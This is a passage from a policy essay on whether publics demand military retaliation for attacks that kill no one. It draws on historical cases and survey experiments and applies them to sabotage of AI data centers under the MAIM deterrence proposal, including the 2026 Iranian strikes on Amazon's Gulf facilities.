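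American presidents have sometimes ordered strikes after physical attacks that hurt no Americans. In August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin without causing American casualties. After reports of a second attack two days later, which historians now believe never happened, Lyndon Johnson ordered the bombing of North Vietnamese naval bases, and Congress authorized wider military action. In 1993 Kuwait foiled a plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush with a car bomb, and Bill Clinton ordered a cruise missile strike on the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service. In October 2016 missiles fired at the destroyer USS *Mason* hurt nobody, but Barack Obama ordered cruise missile strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen.

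In all three cases the attackers had tried to kill Americans and failed. An attempt to kill seems able to bring retaliation even when nobody dies. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers, who wanted a harsher response when an aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot came home safely. These cases are therefore poor guides to how governments respond to sabotage that was never likely to hurt anyone.

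They also do not show that public demand caused the strikes. Johnson announced the bombing on television late in the evening, as it was beginning, so most Americans learned of the retaliation before they had much chance to demand it. Clinton waited more than two months while investigators examined the plot, and there was no large public campaign for missile strikes during that time. Obama acted within days, in the last weeks of a presidential campaign that dominated the news.

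### Restraint has other explanations

The strongest reason to doubt the whole causal chain is that governments often have strategic reasons for restraint, whatever the public thinks. Iran couldn't easily strike the United States over Stuxnet without risking a war it would lose, Albania had no military option, and Trump wanted talks. In each case, low public demand and strategic caution would lead to the same behavior, so we can't tell from the behavior which one was responsible.

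Cases in which opinion and strategy favor different actions are more informative. If a government holds back when voters are furious, or attacks when they are indifferent, public demand was evidently not decisive. The United States did the latter in its 2026 war with Iran. YouGov (2026) found in early March, after Trump had ordered strikes, that only 25% of Americans thought Iran had posed an immediate threat to the United States. In the first half of June, as Trump announced a deal to end the war, Gallup found that 34% approved of the military action.

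Trump had canceled air strikes on Iran in 2019, when public support for force also seems to have been low, so something other than majority demand for war must explain the different decision in 2026. The comparison is loose, because approval of a war in its fourth month isn't the same as demand for one beforehand, and the stakes were different. But it shows that a lack of public demand doesn't reliably prevent the use of force.

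Gallup also found that majorities approved of all the American military actions it had asked about since the 1980s except those in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2017 and 2018. This might mean that presidents usually wait for public support, but Gallup most often asked shortly after an action began, so people might equally have rallied behind the president once it started.

The public record may also be incomplete. Healey and Jervis observe that the responses to the most provocative cyberattacks have been mild, "or perhaps covert and not yet known." If governments retaliate secretly, they retaliate more than the record shows. Secret retaliation would also be hard to attribute to public demand, because it does nothing to satisfy voters. It would suggest that officials had their own reasons for punishing the attacker.

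### Cyber operations in calm times and in a crisis

Healey and Jervis argue that the record of restraint reflects a period, since the end of the Cold War, in which the major powers have mostly been at peace with one another. In such times, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a way to act that kills nobody and threatens the other side less than missiles do. Healey and Jervis's clearest example is the cyber operation of June 2019, which American officials correctly expected Iran not to answer with violence. They also cite a 2020 report suggesting that Iran used cyber operations the same way. According to the report, Iran's supreme leader had blocked large, direct retaliation against the United States and allowed only cyber activity.

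The evidence that the cyber operation relieved pressure is suggestive. Showing that it did would require knowing that Trump would otherwise have bombed Iran, and the reason he gave for canceling the strikes had nothing to do with having a cyber option.

Healey and Jervis describe three ways the calm could end. In one, which they call a spark, hacking itself causes a crisis because states keep taking greater risks until one goes too far. They note that the Pentagon's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018, and that states have used old techniques more boldly. For example, foreign hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns in 2008 to gather intelligence. In 2016 Russia stole emails in much the same way but released them to influence the election.

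Alternatively, a crisis over something else, such as territory, could lead governments to use cyber weapons they had been holding back. The authors call this "pulling out the big guns." A government that expects a war has less reason to worry about revealing its methods or about an operation going wrong, and the victim will be less restrained in its response.

The third possibility, the escalation inversion, is that cyber weapons make the crisis more dangerous. A cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the enemy could repair at any time, so its owner may feel forced to use it before that happens. Both sides may also believe that whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Attacks that are reversible and kill nobody are a safe outlet in calm times, but in a crisis they become tempting because they seem a low-risk way to get ahead. The victim, already expecting war, may see such an attack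 as the start of it.

Healey and Jervis think that if people learn of a major cyberattack during a crisis, their leaders may have no choice but to respond forcefully. They also see a danger in Kreps and Schneider's finding that Americans are less willing to bomb a country after a cyberattack than after a physical attack. An enemy who believes this may decide that a surprise cyberattack is worth trying. Low demand for retaliation would then lead to more attacks, including some that turn out to be more provocative than the attacker expected.

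The argument that hacking is dangerous in a crisis is mostly theoretical, since no two nuclear-armed peers had tested it when Healey and Jervis wrote. The best experimental evidence, from a nuclear wargame by Schneider and colleagues, is mixed. Fear of being hacked made teams cautious, but being able to hack the enemy may have made them bolder. The argument also implies that the same casualty-free hack should provoke more public anger during a military standoff than in an ordinary week, but none of the surveys on retaliation tested this.

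### Public pressure in China and Iran

Public demand may affect policy differently where the government controls the news. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise people cannot reliably learn whether their leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. An authoritarian government that wants to ignore an attack without casualties can often keep it quiet, though deaths are harder to hide. It can also publicize such an attack when public anger would be useful, as Iran did after Natanz.

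People in such countries still have expectations of their governments. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans did in Tomz's experiment. But they approved of vague tough talk even when the government didn't follow through. They also supported restraint more when the government presented it as a step toward future success.

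These results suggest that China's leaders face some public pressure and have effective ways to manage it. A stern statement that commits the government to nothing may satisfy Chinese citizens in roughly the way a minor cyber operation satisfies Americans. However, the experiments involved territorial disputes, which many Chinese people feel strongly about. Citizens might care less about damaged equipment, or more about a humiliating security failure.

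The Chinese government also influences whether the public shows its anger. It allowed large protests in 1999 after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In 2001, when a Chinese pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane, it kept protesters off the streets while it negotiated. Chinese people died in both cases, so the difference in protests owed more to the government's choices than to the harm.

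## What this implies for sabotage of data centers without casualties

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter a race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. A country that controlled superintelligence alone might be able to dominate every rival, so the three expected rivals to attack such a project before it succeeded, and wanted to make that threat the basis of stable deterrence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

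*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes threatened attacks that range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers and, in the extreme, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Since the main targets are computers, an attacker could plausibly wreck a project without killing anyone. Whether that led to war would depend partly on how much retaliation the public in the sabotaged country demanded.

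### Whether the sabotaged country would hit back

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that their scheme for deterring AI projects "doesn't depend on retaliation." A government would sabotage a rival's project as soon as it saw the project as an imminent threat, and the prospect of losing the project should deter the rival. They add that this prospect can deter even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

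Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that fear of the victim's response could deter the saboteur. They point out that a 2018 review of US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous. The United States could also promise massive retaliation in advance, though they call this risky. Their argument explains how the threat of retaliation might work, but not what the victim would do after an attack.

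Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings from American generals as evidence that a vague threat can deter, since no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But the example also helps their critics, because if a vague threat of nuclear retaliation protects the grid, a similar threat might protect data centers.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect public attitudes to change. They write that once national security experts grasp what superintelligence could do, governments will have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad. That may be true of the attacker's own citizens, who would hear that their government had acted in self-defense. To accept the same justification, the victim's citizens would have to believe that their own country's AI project had provoked the attack, which would be hard for people who had just seen a building burn. Many of them would probably agree with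 the critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive."

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* roughly estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, the paper gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three happen.

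Public opinion matters most for the last estimate. Delaney thinks that Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but that backing down could look weak and give hawks an advantage. If public anger cut the chance of backing down from 60% to 30%, the overall figure would fall to about 13%. It would probably fall further, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

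Weak public demand for retaliation could also make sabotage more tempting. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller considers threatening retaliation as one way to protect AI projects. The editors note that such threats are hard to make credible against limited or deniable attacks. The threats become even less credible if voters don't much mind losing computers.

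Better computer security could also push attackers toward the methods most likely to anger the public. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which risks nuclear escalation. Delaney therefore suggests that people who want MAIM to work should favor leaving data centers somewhat vulnerable to hackers.

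Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have proposed ways to avoid the dilemma. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole network of AI companies and infrastructure more resilient. A country that could absorb the loss of a data center would have less need to retaliate, but its leaders would still face pressure from voters who wanted retaliation.

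### Four attacks as the public would see them

No published experiment seems to have asked people how their government should respond to an attack on a data center or an AI project. The nearest exercises put players in the role of officials. In one, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was behind the attack became a key issue. That fits the view that doubt about the attacker matters, but the players weren't responding to sabotage by a rival state, and the exercise didn't measure public demand.

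The predictions below are therefore inferences from experiments about railways, banks, power plants and ships. They assume that the same foreign government is responsible in all four cases, that the attacks do equal financial damage, and that nobody is hurt. "Low" and "high" refer to demand for military retaliation.

| Attack | What people see | If deaths matter most | If the weapon matters most | If doubt matters most |
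|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged training run, never announced | Nothing | None | None | None |
| Cyberattack that the government discloses | An official accusation | Low | Low | High if the accusation is quick and confident |
| Unexplained physical damage | A wrecked building and competing theories | Low | High if people believe it was an attack | Low until investigators identify the culprit |
| Acknowledged missile strike on an emptied site | Footage and a claim of responsibility | Low | High | High |

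Under a broader effects-based view that also counts financial losses, demand for retaliation could be higher in the last three cases, but about the same in each because the losses are equal.

#### A training run that fails quietly

A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model. If one fails, customers may notice nothing, because the company's existing models keep working. All three views therefore predict no public pressure for retaliation.

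The company would probably notice a problem. MIRI points out that developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. But they might mistake sabotage for an ordinary technical failure. If they did identify it, they might say nothing to avoid alarming investors, and the government might also say nothing to protect its intelligence sources.

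*Refining MAIM* describes tabletop exercises on AI competition in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both projects slowed but continued. This suggests that governments might tolerate covert sabotage for some time, although the sample is small and the players didn't face an angry public.

But sabotage can't easily deter a rival if it is completely secret. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival's government won't recognize the warning if it believes a software bug ruined the training run. The attacker would probably have to send a private message, or leave enough evidence for the other government to guess that the failure was sabotage.

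The victim's leaders could then decide whether to tell the public. They might stay silent if they wanted to negotiate, or publicize the attack if they wanted support for retaliation or for more spending on AI, so public demand would depend partly on their choice. If journalists uncovered the sabotage a year later instead, demand would probably be weaker, since Hedgecock and Sukin found that slow discovery lowers support for retaliation.

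#### A cyberattack the government announces

Polls taken after SolarWinds are the closest guide to how the public would react to sabotage that kills no one. They found far more support for sanctions than for air strikes. Sabotage might provoke stronger feelings because it destroys something, whereas the Russian hackers behind SolarWinds mainly stole information. But few people would understand what the saboteurs had destroyed. A ruined AI model leaves no wreckage to film, and its value may be hard to explain.

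If the government blamed China within days and published convincing evidence, the public's reaction would help show whether people hold back because they doubt who was responsible or because of the weapon used. Support for air strikes should come close to the level that follows a physical attack without casualties only if doubt is the main reason.

The public would probably demand less retaliation for a familiar kind of attack. Delaney notes that cyberattacks between rivals are already normal, while missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior.

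#### A fire with no clear cause

After a fire at a data center, people would hear several explanations, such as an accident, an angry employee, domestic protesters or a foreign government. In the United States, protesters would be a plausible explanation. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization, reports that physical sabotage of planned or working data centers is the most common threat online among people angry about AI.

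Doubt about whether a foreign government was responsible could cancel out the effect of physical means on demand for retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people hear about a disclosed cyberattack, 75% of those blame a foreign government, and 20% of those who blame one want air strikes. Then 12% of the public wants air strikes. Suppose also that 80% hear about the fire and only 25% of those blame a foreign government, but 45% of those who blame one want air strikes. Then only 9% of the public wants air strikes, even though people who blame a foreign government are more than twice as likely to want them after the fire.

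Demand for retaliation over the fire could grow later. If new evidence raised the share of people blaming a foreign government to 75%, the share demanding retaliation would triple to 27%. The actual increase might be smaller, because anger could fade during the investigation. Demand might also rise before any evidence appeared. Jardine and his coauthors found that Americans need less proof against a rival than against an ally, so an early accusation against China might persuade many people.

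#### A missile strike on an empty building

In the last case, a foreign government warns the staff to leave, destroys the data center with missiles and claims responsibility. Most experiments leave out attacks like this, which are physical and clearly attributed but kill nobody. If public demand for retaliation were nearly as high as after a lethal strike, deaths would matter less than the effects-based view implies. If demand were low, neither the use of missiles nor the claim of responsibility would be enough by itself to produce strong demand.

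The closest evidence comes from the loss of drones, and it is mixed. No team in Lin-Greenberg's wargames recommended a strike after losing a drone, but Trump prepared air strikes after Iran shot one down in 2019, then canceled them. A data center on American soil would probably matter more to people than a drone near Iran, because it costs much more and an enemy able to hit it could also hit an office building or an apartment block.

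The warning would show that the attacker didn't want to kill anyone, which might matter to people who judge an attack by the danger it creates. But it would also make the strike a public demonstration that the country couldn't protect itself. Bloch and McManus argue that open attacks are harder to ignore than deniable ones for much the same reason.

People who want a proportionate response might favor destroying one of the attacker's data centers after giving a similar warning. This would avoid Trump's objection to the 2019 strikes, which was that they would have killed too many people. Missiles would then have hit both countries, though each side might believe its own response was restrained.

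Public opinion might also form too late to influence the most dangerous decisions. Officials who detected missiles heading for the United States would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the warheads were nuclear or whether the targeted data center was empty.

### What could raise the demand for retaliation

#### The cost of the damage

Hendrycks and Khoja write that developing the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Destroying that hardware could therefore cause losses on the scale that made respondents in Leal and Musgrave's experiment want to retaliate as harshly as they did when an attack killed several people. Making a training run fail would destroy less because the computers would survive, though the months of lost time could be very expensive.

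Public demand for retaliation may also depend on who bears the loss. When hackers rob a bank's customers, respondents can easily imagine losing their own savings. The direct loss from a destroyed data center would fall mainly on a large company and its insurers. Amazon committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). A loss of $3 billion, the smaller theft in Kreps and Das's experiment, would be about 1.4% of that. Voters might not feel they had lost anything themselves unless services failed or share prices fell.

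#### Home soil and national pride

Delaney expects China to fear fierce retaliation, especially after physical strikes on American soil. This seems reasonable, but experiments provide little direct evidence for it, because researchers haven't compared responses to the same casualty-free attack at home and abroad. Gomez and Winger found that allied deaths didn't significantly raise Americans' demand for retaliation, which suggests that location could matter, although the victims' nationality may matter more. An attack on an American company's data center in an allied country would fall somewhere between an attack at home and an attack on an ally.

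Pride could make a small attack seem much larger. If leaders have told the public for years that the country must win the AI race, an attack on its leading project would look like an attempt to deny the country that victory. Wildeford and Delaney think that negotiating with China after such threats could look like giving in to blackmail, though opposition to war could push the United States toward a settlement.

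Most Americans don't seem to rank the race that highly. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports a June survey in which 29% of voters thought building more data centers was important for national security and competing with China, while 54% thought the centers weren't worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure. An attack could change those priorities, since people often value something more after an enemy tries to destroy it. Pride could matter more in China, where the government can encourage public anger or hold it back.

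#### Hospitals that lose their computers

Some data centers mainly train AI models, while others run the everyday systems of hospitals, banks and governments. Destroying a training site might disrupt few people's lives, but destroying one that houses both could cut doctors off from patient records, even if the attacker meant to destroy only the AI computers. POLITICO's poll suggests that many people would consider a cyberattack that shut down hospitals an act of war.

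But the type of target mattered relatively little in Leal and Musgrave's experiment, according to Inkstick. People might therefore react more strongly to news that patients had suffered than to news that hackers had affected a hospital.

If the outage killed patients, the attack would no longer be casualty-free, but officials might take weeks to confirm the deaths and might disagree about how many the outage had caused. Delaney suggests building data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation.

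#### Staff killed by mistake

An attacker can't be certain that a building is empty. A guard might stay behind, or a technician might return to save equipment. If the three-country team is right that there is a threshold at the first death, a single death could sharply change the public's reaction.

A campaign of sabotage is more likely to kill someone than a single strike, even if every strike is planned to avoid casualties. If each strike has a 5% chance of killing someone and the strikes are independent, the chance of at least one death in ten strikes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An attacker might need that many strikes to stop an AI project. MIRI argues that AI hardware can be spread across many places and owners, which makes it hard to destroy enough of it.

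The attacker could apologize and insist that the death was an accident. That might help, but people who had just watched a foreign missile destroy a building would have little reason to believe this.

### Whether people would avenge data centers they dislike

Americans turned against new local data centers in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed building them in their area, up 12 points from a survey in February and March. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which surveyed more than 3,200 adults, found that about 20% supported a local data center, compared with just under half in national polls six months earlier.

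Opposition to building data centers doesn't show that people would accept a foreign attack on them or oppose fighting back. Someone can campaign against a new airport runway and still be furious if another country bombs the airport. Sabotage also wouldn't solve the problems that local opponents complain about, and it could make them worse if it damaged the power supply. Taxpayers might have to help pay for repairs.

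Much of the opposition also depends on what companies offer. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that opposition fell from 57% to 38% when the proposal came with AI safety rules. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its wording may have favored them. Still, the 19-point drop suggests that many opponents don't hate data centers enough to welcome their destruction.

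Some people might feel differently because they object to AI itself. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports polling by Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI companies, in which only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data center. Nearly half of respondents supported a temporary ban on construction. Axios sees the results as a sign of broader anger about AI. People who want AI development to stop might see a casualty-free attack on an advanced project as partly good news, even if they distrust the government that carried it out.

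Yet Annenberg found that Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable while opposition to local data centers rose. Growing hostility to AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase, and concerns about electricity, water and costs may explain more of it. If so, the increase is weak evidence about whether people would be less willing to retaliate for an attack on an AI project.

Corporate ownership might also lower demand for retaliation, since voters may think a rich company can pay for its own repairs, but Leal and Musgrave's finding about targets is evidence against a large effect. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. A company's data center could quickly become a national symbol if the president called it one.

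### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The next day, Iran attacked American-owned data centers in the Gulf with drones, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026). The drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and others hit the company's operations in Bahrain (*Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, Geo News, 2026).

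Haranas reports that about six months later, Amazon gave up on restoring part of what it had lost. Amazon divides each region of its cloud service into availability zones, which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently. The strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain and effectively took the whole region offline. In the Emirates, Amazon couldn't recover data stored only in one of the region's three zones. Some customers therefore lost data permanently, as *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) also reports.

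The damage shows that a few drones can disrupt a cloud service for months. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at a huge planned data center complex in the Emirates, and that the attacks had added a major risk for American companies considering investing there. An attacker that wanted to slow AI development could scare off future investment as well as destroy existing computers.

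It is unclear whether the drone strikes on the data centers killed or injured anyone. Iran has made little effort to disown them. In *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), its state broadcaster, Press TV, presents them as retaliation for American and Israeli aggression. The case therefore resembles the acknowledged missile strike more than the unexplained fire, except that the Gulf data centers weren't known to be empty.

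#### What Americans wanted

No pollster seems to have asked Americans how to respond to the drone strikes on the data centers. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 27% approved of the American strikes on Iran and 43% disapproved, but it ended on March 1, too early to measure a reaction to the drones. *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran* (Lange, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents thought Trump was too willing to use military force. Much of the public was thus already skeptical of the war when the drones hit American property.

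More than four months later, only 12.4% of Americans thought the country should declare war on Iran and send its army and navy to fight, while 72.9% thought it should not, according to Verasight's *Americans broadly disapprove of a war with Iran* (2026). The drone strikes evidently hadn't produced lasting majority demand for a full war. But people could still have supported limited air strikes, and some may have forgotten or never heard about the attacks on the data centers.

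Polls of Americans can't show whether an attack on home soil would have made a difference, because the strikes destroyed a company's property in friendly countries. The reaction in the Gulf might be more revealing, since the data centers stood on Emirati and Bahraini soil and the strikes damaged local services and those governments' plans to become centers of AI.

#### The war that was already under way

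The official reaction is just as hard to isolate. The United States was already bombing Iran when the drones hit the data centers, so American officials could have punished Iran for the damage without announcing a separate response. Later American strikes don't show that officials were retaliating for the data centers, and the lack of an announcement wouldn't show that they were indifferent.

Iranian attacks had also killed people, including American service members in Kuwait (Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran*). These deaths gave anyone who wanted revenge a stronger reason than damaged computers, and they probably drew attention away from Amazon's losses. The United States had also struck first, so some Americans may have considered Iran's response predictable or even justified. In the scenario that worries Delaney,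 China would attack an AI project while at peace with the United States.

TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July the aerospace branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said it had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. If true, this is the closest real case to an acknowledged missile strike on a data center. But the Guards had reasons to exaggerate the damage, and the earlier drone strikes had already crippled Amazon's operations in Bahrain. The announcement came after Verasight's poll, so the poll can't show how Americans reacted to it.

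The Gulf strikes weaken one argument against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney had written that people regarded missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale." At least one government has now attacked commercial data centers openly, which may make the next attack seem less extraordinary. The precedent is strongest in wartime. Delaney expected that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, further attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish, and the public would judge them alongside sunken ships and dead sailors.
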